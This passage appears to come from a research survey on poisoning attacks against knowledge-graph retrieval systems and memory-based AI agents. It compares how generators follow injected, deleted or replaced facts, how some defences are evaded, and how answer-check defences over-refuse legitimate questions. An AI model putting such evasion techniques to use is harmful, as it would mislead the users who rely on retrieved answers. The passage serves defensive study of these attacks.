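To compare language models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model that writes RoG's answers but kept RoG's retrieved paths and prompt, apart from small formatting changes. They evidently tested on WebQSP, because the clean and attacked scores for RoG's own model match its results on that set. The "lost" columns give each drop as a share of the clean score.

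| Generator | F1, clean | F1, attack | F1 lost | Hits@1, clean | Hits@1, attack | Hits@1 lost | Exact match lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44% | 46.6 | 26.8 | 42% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41% | 32.5 | 27.7 | 15% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36% | 64.1 | 35.8 | 44% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43% | 67.0 | 37.7 | 44% | 72% |
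| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39% | 61.4 | 32.5 | 47% | 78% |
| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% | 79.6 | 48.5 | 39% | 81% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more sensitive to poisoning. The absolute losses seem to support this, though a model with a higher clean score also has more points to lose. RoG's own model, which was fine-tuned on graph questions, had the highest clean F1 score and lost 32 points, while Llama 2 had the lowest and lost 18.

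The pattern mostly disappears when each loss is measured as a share of the model's score before the attack. RoG's model lost the largest share of its F1 score, but Llama 2, the weakest model, came second. By Hits@1, RoG's model lost a smaller share than GPT-4 did, and by exact match Llama 2 lost the largest share. RoG's model still had the highest F1 and Hits@1 of the six after the attack, so the risk of a poisoned graph is little reason to choose one of the others instead. The results do show that training on a graph gives no protection against false facts in it.

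RoG's model may do worst on one measure and fairly well on another because its training taught it to list every answer its paths lead to. False answers would then join the list and lower precision, without always coming first. The 15% for Llama 3.1 probably doesn't indicate robustness. Llama's clean Hits@1 was far below its F1 score, which suggests that something other than an answer, such as an introductory line, often came first in its output.

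The newest of the six generators, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, is well behind the models of late 2026, so the ranking may not hold for those. Chen and colleagues also found that attack success varied with the generator when they poisoned LightRAG, and they also attribute this to differences in how models handle conflicts with their own knowledge.

### Does knowing the right answer help?

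Injection leaves the true fact in the graph, so the generator may be choosing between the true fact and the injected one, as well as between evidence and memory. Dell'Oro removed the first choice by replacing the correct answers wherever they appeared in a question's graph. In the toy graph, every mention of Vestria would become Corvia. This is close to the replacement attack that the injection and deletion studies did not test, although it also changes triples unrelated to the question.

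Each graph had four altered versions. In the examples from the prompt that created them, Benjamin Franklin becomes Thomas Washington in the slight version, Yi Zhou in the significant one and Benjamjam Franklerford in the comical one. The fourth version replaces most answers with a meaningless string of eight characters. RoG and GCR retrieved paths for 1,462 WebQSP questions, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, wrote a single answer to each. Its prompt included an instruction to rely solely on the paths and a warning that the answer might seem wrong.

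The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the altered answer from the graph, the original answer, or something else.

| Graph | RoG: altered | RoG: original | RoG: other | GCR: altered | GCR: original | GCR: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes | 50 | 21 | 30 | 64 | 10 | 26 |
| Significant changes | 39 | 20 | 41 | 52 | 11 | 37 |
| Comical changes | 42 | 25 | 33 | 63 | 10 | 27 |
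| Meaningless strings | 7 | 35 | 58 | 24 | 21 | 55 |

With the unaltered graph, the model gave a correct answer to 80% of questions using RoG's paths and 87% using GCR's.

RoG plans from the question alone, so it retrieved at least one correct path for 87% of questions in every version of the graph. The fall from 80% to 50% with slight changes must therefore have come from the generator. GCR's retrieval got somewhat worse, because its model reads entity names as it writes a path. But for both systems, in every altered version, a correct path was in the evidence at least 70% of the time when the system failed to give the graph's answer.

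Parametric knowledge gave GPT-4.1-nano little protection against false answers, at least when the model was prompted to set that knowledge aside. Among questions with a correct path, it gave RoG's slightly altered answer to 57% of those it had answered correctly without a graph and 54% of those it had not. With GCR, the figures were 72% and 67%.

The comparison is imprecise, however, because the test without a graph did not reliably measure what the model knew. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong and found that 44 were acceptable but missing from the test set or phrased differently there. The model could therefore answer many of the questions in the "unknown" group.

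Surprisingly, the model also adopted the comical names at least as often as the more realistic significant changes. An absurd name may still look like the right kind of answer, whereas the significant changes deliberately moved many answers to another domain, so that a smartphone could become a walkie-talkie. The data may also contain a mistake. The thesis prints the same prompt for altering places as for altering people, and that prompt asks for a first and last name. If it was used, some countries were replaced with people's names, and the model may have rejected them because they didn't fit the question.

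Dell'Oro also tested the full GPT-4.1, but on only 86 questions because of the cost. With RoG and slight changes, it gave the altered answer 42% of the time and the original 30% of the time. The full model looks more resistant than the nano version, but the 95% interval for the 42% runs from 31% to 52%, so the difference could easily be chance.

In these tests, the evidence usually contained the whole path, but sometimes a model has to combine a retrieved fact with one it learned in training. Suppose a retriever returns only the false claim that a town is in Corvia, and the model learned in training that a famous film was shot in that town. To give the attacker's answer, the model has to accept the false claim and still use what it learned for the other step.

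*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) used yes-or-no questions about causes to test how well models combine a stated premise with what they already know. In one example, the model is told that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they knew, 60% to 75% when it was new to them, and close to 50%, no better than guessing, when it contradicted what they knew. They sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes followed it too literally. The premises were hypothetical rather than retrieved, but the results suggest that a false triple is less dependable for an attacker if the model has to supply the rest of the path.

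### When the evidence is cut, crowded or swapped

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on several kinds of edited evidence. Each of its 4,028 questions about Wikidata had five versions of the evidence and the same four answer options: the true answer, a false replacement, "Insufficient information to answer" and one other wrong answer. The table applies the five versions to the toy question and gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the expected answer when the system always supplied the graph.

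| Evidence | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Vestria | 60.9 |
| One link on the path removed | Insufficient information | 54.6 |
| Other entities of the right type added | Vestria | 59.3 |
| Highly connected entities added | Vestria | 59.9 |
| Vestria replaced by Corvia | Corvia | 42.4 |

In the last row, Pham and colleagues count Corvia as the right answer because the evidence supports it. In a study of attacks, the same answer would count as a success for the attacker. The model followed the replaced evidence less than half the time. Some of its failures to follow it were ordinary errors rather than resistance, since the model also missed 39% of questions when the evidence was complete and true.

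Adding other entities of the right type lowered the score by only 1.6 points, but this doesn't mean the model can withstand injection. In the published example, the question asks for France's currency, and the added fact names the franc as a former currency, which is true and doesn't contradict the euro. A triple placing Halmer in Corvia, however, contradicts the true one.

The version with a missing link resembles deletion. In 55% of cases, the model recognised that the evidence was insufficient. In some of the others, it may have recalled the true answer from training. *GRACE* marks such answers as wrong, although a user might welcome them.

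Pham and colleagues then added a small trained network that indicates to the generator which facts are relevant to the question, without changing the facts. In a separate set of runs, this raised accuracy on complete evidence from 62.8% to 69.0%. It also raised the rate at which the model followed replaced answers by 7.6 points. But when a link was missing, correct refusals fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. The remaining facts were still relevant, and highlighting them seems to have made the model more likely to answer from an incomplete path. If someone deletes Halmer's country, for example, the triple linking the film to Halmer is still relevant but doesn't answer the question.

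A second component estimates whether the evidence as a whole is enough to answer the question, and makes the system refuse if it isn't. It raised correct refusals to 67.9%. It also refused some questions that the evidence did answer, so accuracy with added entities of the right type fell from 62.1% to 60.1%. The results for missing links are hard to apply to attacks because about 99% of the cut versions contained an "Unknown entity" label, which may have revealed the gap. An attacker could delete a link without leaving such a label.

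### What a model does with nothing useful to read

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) tested generation separately from retrieval by altering text after it was retrieved. The evidence was three passages instead of triples, and the generator was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Simple rules swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer.

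The table shows the results as percentages. The first column of results covers only questions the model had answered correctly with unaltered passages.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating altered content | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The model usually lost correct answers without adopting the false content. With all three passages altered, it lost 72% of its correct answers but repeated altered content in only 15% of runs. Instead, it refused much more often. Refusing didn't always mean that it had rejected the false content, because 58% of the answers that repeated it also declined to commit to an answer.

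In the control runs, the model answered 78% of questions correctly with unaltered passages and 84% with no passages. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it refused to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions without them. Fasolino concludes that under such an instruction, the evidence replaces the model's knowledge rather than competing with it.

That conclusion fits the irrelevant passages, but it is too strong in general. GPT-4.1-nano received a similar instruction from Dell'Oro and still gave the original answer to 10% to 35% of questions. The two studies used different models, and Fasolino's prompt let the model decline, while Dell'Oro's required an answer. The wording of the prompt may therefore largely determine how a model responds after a deletion. A system that can decline might report that it lacks the information, while one that has to answer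 will use its memory or the remaining facts.

The study is small, with 37 distinct questions. About half the runs with three altered passages used inserted negations, which the study's test for adoption detects poorly. In an earlier version, a rounding error put an altered passage in every run of the baseline, which was meant to have none. Fasolino reran the experiment and withdrew several findings, including a ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

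### When an edit changes nothing

An unchanged score after an attack can mean that a system is robust or that its answers never depended on the graph's facts. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) found signs of the second explanation in an older generation of systems. These answered multiple-choice questions by combining BERT, a text model, with a separate network that encoded part of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. After training the systems, Raman and colleagues changed or deleted nearly every link in the graph.

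On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the MHGRN system scored 62.0% without a graph and 68.0% with one. With all but ten of the graph's links deleted, it still scored 67.6%. Replacing the encoded graph with a random vector gave 65.9%, so about two thirds of the gain remained without any graph information.

The results were different on CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet itself. MHGRN scored 53.4% without a graph and 57.2% with one, and random changes and deletions lowered its score to between 51.0% and 53.4%, so the links did matter here. But Raman and colleagues also trained a program to change the relations in ways that preserved accuracy, and MHGRN scored 55.5% with the resulting graph, although few of its links still made sense. They conclude that the systems don't use graphs as people do, which is a weaker claim than saying the systems ignore graphs.

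Modern generators read facts as text, so these numbers don't apply to them, but the problem of interpretation does. In one of the *GRACE* experiments, a filter skipped the graph for the 68% of questions that the model could probably answer without it, and accuracy on complete evidence fell only from 60.9% to 59.5%. An attack on the graph would not have affected the answers to the skipped questions, so a high score on them would not show whether the model can recognise false evidence.

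### Wrong answers that sound right

People often judge an answer by how sure it sounds. One experiment tested whether that helps with a poisoned LightRAG system, using the questions about building regulations. Poisoning lowered strict accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of answers in strongly assertive wording fell by only 4.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 1.4, so there may have been no change. Hedging words were about as rare as before.

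Incorrect answers may have sounded more certain than correct ones. In the poisoned runs, 75% of the answers marked incorrect used strong wording, compared with 56% of the correct ones. But only 16 answers were marked incorrect, which is too few to establish a difference.

In a second experiment, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model gave the top rating to 95% of its answers on the clean collection and 75% on the poisoned one, but many of the top-rated answers on the poisoned collection were still wrong. Only 62% of them were correct, compared with 91% on the clean collection.

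He also measured how often the model gave a correct answer a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. Ratings unrelated to correctness would score 0.5 on this measure, and perfect ratings would score 1. The model scored 0.65 on the clean collection and 0.49 on the poisoned one, so its confidence on the poisoned collection no longer indicated which answers to check.

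## Which defences reduce the damage, and at what cost

Most defences remove or rank lower anything suspicious in the graph, the evidence or the answer. This can work against an injected triple such as (Halmer, located_in, Corvia). It doesn't help when (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) has been deleted, because every remaining triple is true and filtering can only remove more of them. Detecting a deletion requires comparing the graph with a trusted copy, or with another source that still has the fact.

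Tran and colleagues sort defences for text retrieval by the stage at which they act. The table sorts graph defences the same way, starting with the edit, and shows what each kind can catch in principle.

| Where the defence acts | False triple added | True triple removed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to write | Yes, if the attacker edits the graph directly | Yes, on the same condition |
| Provenance and credibility labels | Yes, if the triple comes from a less trusted source | No, unless someone also checks for missing entries |
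| Checks on facts and paths | Yes, if the triple contradicts something else | Only by comparison with another source |
| Training or instructing the generator | Sometimes, if the model can recognise the conflict | The model can learn to decline, but the fact is still missing |
| Checks on the finished answer | No, if the false evidence supports the answer | Can stop an unsupported guess |

Replacing a fact defeats more of these defences than adding one, because it leaves no contradiction to find.

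### Permission to write

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested direct edits to a working graph of software code with 42 million entities, which AI agents query through a tool. The agents' connections shared a database session without per-user permissions, so anyone logged in could write to the graph. In one test, the researchers added a made-up function that supposedly made user input safe, and an agent concluded that a security risk appeared to be under control. When the question pointed to the relevant entry, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, the rate was between 3% and 55%.

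Read-only access blocked this route completely, almost by definition, and would also stop deletions. But it doesn't protect against planted documents or other corruption of the process that fills the graph, and Wikidata could not adopt it without giving up open editing.

### Provenance and credibility labels

A system that accepts outside contributions can still treat them differently from other text. *GraphRAG under Fire* tested this by adding a sentence to each source text rating its trustworthiness, with 5 out of 5 for clean text and 3 out of 5 for poisoned text. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

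This was the best result of any defence in that study, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, even though the researchers assigned the ratings knowing which texts were poisoned. A real system would have to estimate the ratings, and would sometimes give a low rating to a true source. The study gives no figure for the effect of the labels on clean accuracy.

He tested a stricter version as one of three defensive layers for LightRAG. It uses a manifest, a list of approved documents with a digital fingerprint of each. Passages from approved documents get a ranking bonus, and all others get a penalty. The test used 72 questions attacked with the adapted version of GragPoison. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 86%, without making the system refuse any of the attacked questions.

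The filter caused almost no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions. In a separate test without poison, accuracy didn't change, though a loss of almost five points was within the margin of error. This is expected when every document is on the list, because they all get the same bonus and stay in the same order. However, the filter also penalises passages that only one search route finds, and accuracy fell by 32 points when it used a different graph search for that comparison.

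He then tested what happens to a legitimate document that is not on the list. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection and wrote 20 questions that depended on it.

| Amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 |
| In the collection but not on the list | 17 |
| In the collection and on the list | 16 |

Blocking the amendment seemed to do no harm, but only because the filter had not fully blocked it. The filter kept the amendment's passages out of the prompt but let through the descriptions that LightRAG had extracted from it. He found the amendment's distinctive wording in those descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where he could check. The planted claims that survived the filter got through the same way. A filter that also blocked the descriptions would probably bring the score for an unlisted amendment down towards 3. He recommends checking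 documents before the software extracts anything from them.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured a similar trade-off in the memory of an AI agent, which stores text instead of a graph. False statements making up 1.2% of the memory lowered accuracy from 85% to 30%. The defence ranked each memory by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source

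An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than b/a times the gap in trust, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. At the default weights, a lead of 0.175 was enough. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the wording of the question, so the defence had no detectable effect.

A larger trust weight raised the required lead to about 0.54. It also raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the true answers also came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%, because the ranking excluded the true evidence for all 120 questions. Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of weighting has no usable setting for such data, and suggests, but has not built, a version that reserves a limited number of places for untrusted material.

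Provenance also fails when false content carries a trusted label. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues changed the properties of existing entries, the entries kept their legitimate origin and models trusted them almost every time, even when the graph preserved its edit history. Karunanidhi cites Louck's proof that a system can't rely on a claim's content or recorded history if an attacker can pass the claim through the agent's own summaries. LightRAG has much the same problem because its merged descriptions don't record their sources.

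### Checks on facts and paths

According to He, the 2026 defence HoG-GRAG (Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues) splits a question into ordered sub-questions, looks for inconsistencies at each hop, and prunes suspect entities and relations. For *The Grey Ferry*, the sub-questions would be where the crew filmed and then which country Halmer is in. After an injection, the second would have two answers, Vestria and Corvia, which would clearly signal an inconsistency. The system would still need a basis for pruning Corvia instead of Vestria.

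He's graph layer avoids the need to choose by comparing facts with a trusted table of 145 entries, each giving an official value such as a minimum width. The layer deleted any link that contradicted an entry. It had no measurable effect, changing the share of correct answers to poisoned questions by less than three percentage points in every combination with the other layers.

Three problems limited the trusted-table layer. It could check only 67 of the 150 questions. The attack usually introduced a claim that a different rule applied, without contradicting a number in the table. And deleting a link left the poisoned passage in the collection, where LightRAG could still find it. RoG and GCR read only triples, so they would avoid the last problem, and a trusted table might work better there. The table would also be one of the few checks that could reveal a deletion, if someone used it to look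 for missing values.

Comparing the graph with another source worked better for Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues. When they let agents consult other tools, blind trust in the false data fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model. The defence seems to work only when the other source contradicts the graph. In one case, an agent looked for a record of the supposed security fix, found none, and concluded that not every change is recorded. An agent that explains away missing evidence like this would probably overlook a deletion too.

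Checks that look only at the text do much worse. Karunanidhi's memory system screened every new entry with a filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. The filter rejected none of the 360 false facts, because a plain false statement looks like a plain true one. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, perplexity checks were no better than chance at recognising poison written by GPT-4o. Catching 80% of the poison written by a Llama model meant wrongly flagging 60% of clean text. Wen and colleagues report that their edits of a few words evaded existing defences.

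### Training or instructing the generator

*DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues) trains the language model itself to handle a damaged graph. It shows the model pairs of answers, one based on a clean graph and one on a corrupted graph, and trains it to prefer the first. It also trains the model to represent a piece of the graph and a harmlessly altered copy similarly, and a corrupted copy differently. Meanwhile, another model learns to produce more confusing corruptions, so the training gets harder.

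The test corrupted up to 30% of the links in a Wikidata graph, with equal shares of added links, deleted links and changed relations. The table shows exact-match scores on HotpotQA at 30% corruption for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows the drop in score as a share of the score with the uncorrupted graph.

| Training | Clean graph | Corrupted graph | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
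| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0% |
| ATM, the best earlier method | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9% |

DMI-RAG is unusual in including deletions, and it also improved accuracy on the clean graph. But Fei and colleagues combine the three kinds of edit in one score, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from handling missing facts. They also don't say how close the corrupted links were to each question's entities, and an attacker would concentrate edits near those entities.

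Most of the extra computation is in training, which took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 processors, or roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Fei and colleagues put this at 3.5 times what ordinary fine-tuning requires. They call the overhead when answering questions negligible, but responses took 38% longer.

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustGraphRAG, which builds a small graph from five retrieved documents and warns the model that the documents may contain errors. When they contained false facts, GPT-4o-mini reported errors 100% of the time with the best version of the prompt, which also let it use its own knowledge. A simpler system that read the documents as plain text reported errors 77% of the time.

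But the model gave the right answer only 35% of the time with the graph, compared with 71% with plain text and 96% with no documents at all. When the prompt restricted it to the graph, it scored 0%. All the documents in this test contained errors, so a model that always reported an error would also have got a perfect detection score. Amamou and colleagues report that the model corrected 86% of the errors it detected, which is hard to reconcile with 35% accuracy. The graph did help the older GPT-3.5, but only raised its accuracy from 9% to 24%.

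Other changes to prompts have achieved little. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that a more cautious system prompt had no effect. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, allowing the model to use its own knowledge lowered GragPoison's success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points.

### Checks on the finished answer

The last layer of He's system checks each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cites, using a small model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. If the evidence doesn't clearly support a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

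He ran all eight combinations of the three layers, three times each. The graph layer made so little difference that the table leaves it out. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Provenance filter | 2.3 | 0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
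| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Both | 0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

The system in the last row has the lowest attack success, but it refuses three quarters of the poisoned questions and either declines or wrongly answers most of the clean ones. All four combinations that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on clean ones.

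Without any defence, 34 of the 216 responses to poisoned questions were attack successes and 91 were correct. With all three layers of defence, no attack succeeded, but 172 responses were refusals and only 36 were correct. The defence therefore prevented 34 false answers but reduced the number of correct ones by 55. An attack can't succeed on a question that the system refuses, so a system that refused every question would also have no successful attacks.

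None of the defence layers detected that a statement was false. The provenance filter removed the planted passages because they were not on the list. In the main run, the answer check found no contradictions and withheld answers only because it could not confirm them. Six of the seven defended combinations met the target of halving the attack's success rate, four of them largely by refusing to answer.

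The layers also interfered with each other, which testing each one separately would not have shown. The filter alone added 44 points of accuracy on poisoned questions, but it added only 15 when the answer check was on, because the check withheld many of the correct answers that the filter had made possible.

A better answer check might refuse less often. LightRAG cites whole files, so He's checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. But any such check has a more basic weakness, because a planted document supports the false answer it was written to produce. Without the provenance filter, He's checker tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

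Defences that compare several answers to the same question don't depend on the cited evidence, but they helped little. *GraphRAG under Fire* tested whether the model's reasoning stayed the same across three attempts, which stopped about 10% of attacks on geographical and medical questions and none on cybersecurity questions. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried a "blind devil's advocate", and half of its alarms were false.

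Answer checks are better suited to deletion. If Halmer's country is missing, nothing in the evidence supports a guess of Corvia, so the system should withhold it. It would also withhold the right answer, Vestria, if the model remembered it from training. He didn't test this, because none of his attacks deleted anything.

### When the fact is missing

Refusing to answer avoids an error, but the system needs another way to find the fact before it can give the user the right answer. The simplest protection is to store important facts in more than one form or source, provided the retriever can use the alternatives.

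INSES, a system that Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, describe, can continue a search where the graph has no link. It starts from the entities in the question and repeats two operations, up to six times by default:

1. A language model reads the triples around the current entities, keeps those that look useful, and decides whether they are enough to answer.
2. If they are not, the system adds entities whose embeddings are very similar to the current ones, even if no triple connects them.

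Adding similar entities raised exact match from 32% to 44% on MuSiQue and from 53% to 58% on HotpotQA. In another test, which used graphs built from 100 articles with three extraction methods, INSES found enough evidence more often than each method's own retriever, with average gains of 4.7%, 9.1% and 27.5%.

INSES mainly repairs graphs that split one thing into several entities. If an extracted graph has both "Halmer" and "Halmer-on-Sea", the search can use their similarity to move from one to the other. This might undo some of the damage from edits that make a text's references unclear. But if someone deletes the only triple that places Halmer in Vestria, similarity can't replace that link. The names "Halmer" and "Vestria" have little in common, and even if the search reached Vestria, no triple would state how the two are related.

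The same ability could help an attacker. Simple poisoning often fails because its false facts stay isolated in the graph. INSES could connect "Republic of Corvia" to Corvia and a planted claim about "Halmer Town" to Halmer, so the attacker would no longer need to guess the exact names in the graph.

Gao and Metaxas acknowledge that INSES may create spurious connections, and they rely on the language model to reject them. They didn't test INSES with an attacker, but their own illustration shows the risk even without one. It presents a link from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" as a useful discovery, but the question mentions the Greenwood Laboratory School, which is in Springfield, Missouri. A language model would be even less likely to catch such a mistake in a private graph, where it has no knowledge of its own to draw on.

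INSES discards its inferred links after each question. Gao and Metaxas warn against storing them permanently, because an error would then spread. If a system saved facts it had inferred from an injected triple, removing that triple later would not remove those facts.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from tests against attackers who did not change their method to get around the defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), for example, combines checks when documents enter a text collection, when the system retrieves them and when it writes the answer. These checks cut attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 questions, but the attacker did not adapt to them. Karunanidhi's attacker wrote each false statement once, without testing it, so Karunanidhi treats the damage as a minimum. The credibility labels in *GraphRAG under Fire* were ordinary sentences in the text, and nobody tested a planted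 document that carried its own high rating.

In a 2026 study cited by He, Yang and colleagues found that a trained reranker, which reorders search results, suppresses planted text. However, an attacker who changed about 1% of the characters regained most of the success lost to the reranker.

He did test an adaptive attacker, with a separate version of the attack for each layer. None did better than the ordinary attack against the full defence, but the experiment was a weak test of robustness:

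- The provenance filter removed every planted passage, however well it was written, so the other two layers had nothing to judge.
- No version aimed at the extracted descriptions, which were the known way past the filter. He discovered that route only after running the main experiments.
- Each version wrote its text in one pass. He had planned to let the attacker revise it using the answer checker's verdicts, but never connected that step.
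- When He switched on only the answer check, the system refused about 98% of questions under the ordinary attack, which left almost no answers to compare.

Fei and colleagues tested three attackers who knew exactly how DMI-RAG worked. They report that the defence still detected the corruptions in every case, and argue that an edit designed to evade one half of the training becomes easier to detect with the other half. They give a detection rate for these attacks but no exact-match scores, so it is unclear how many questions the model still answered correctly.
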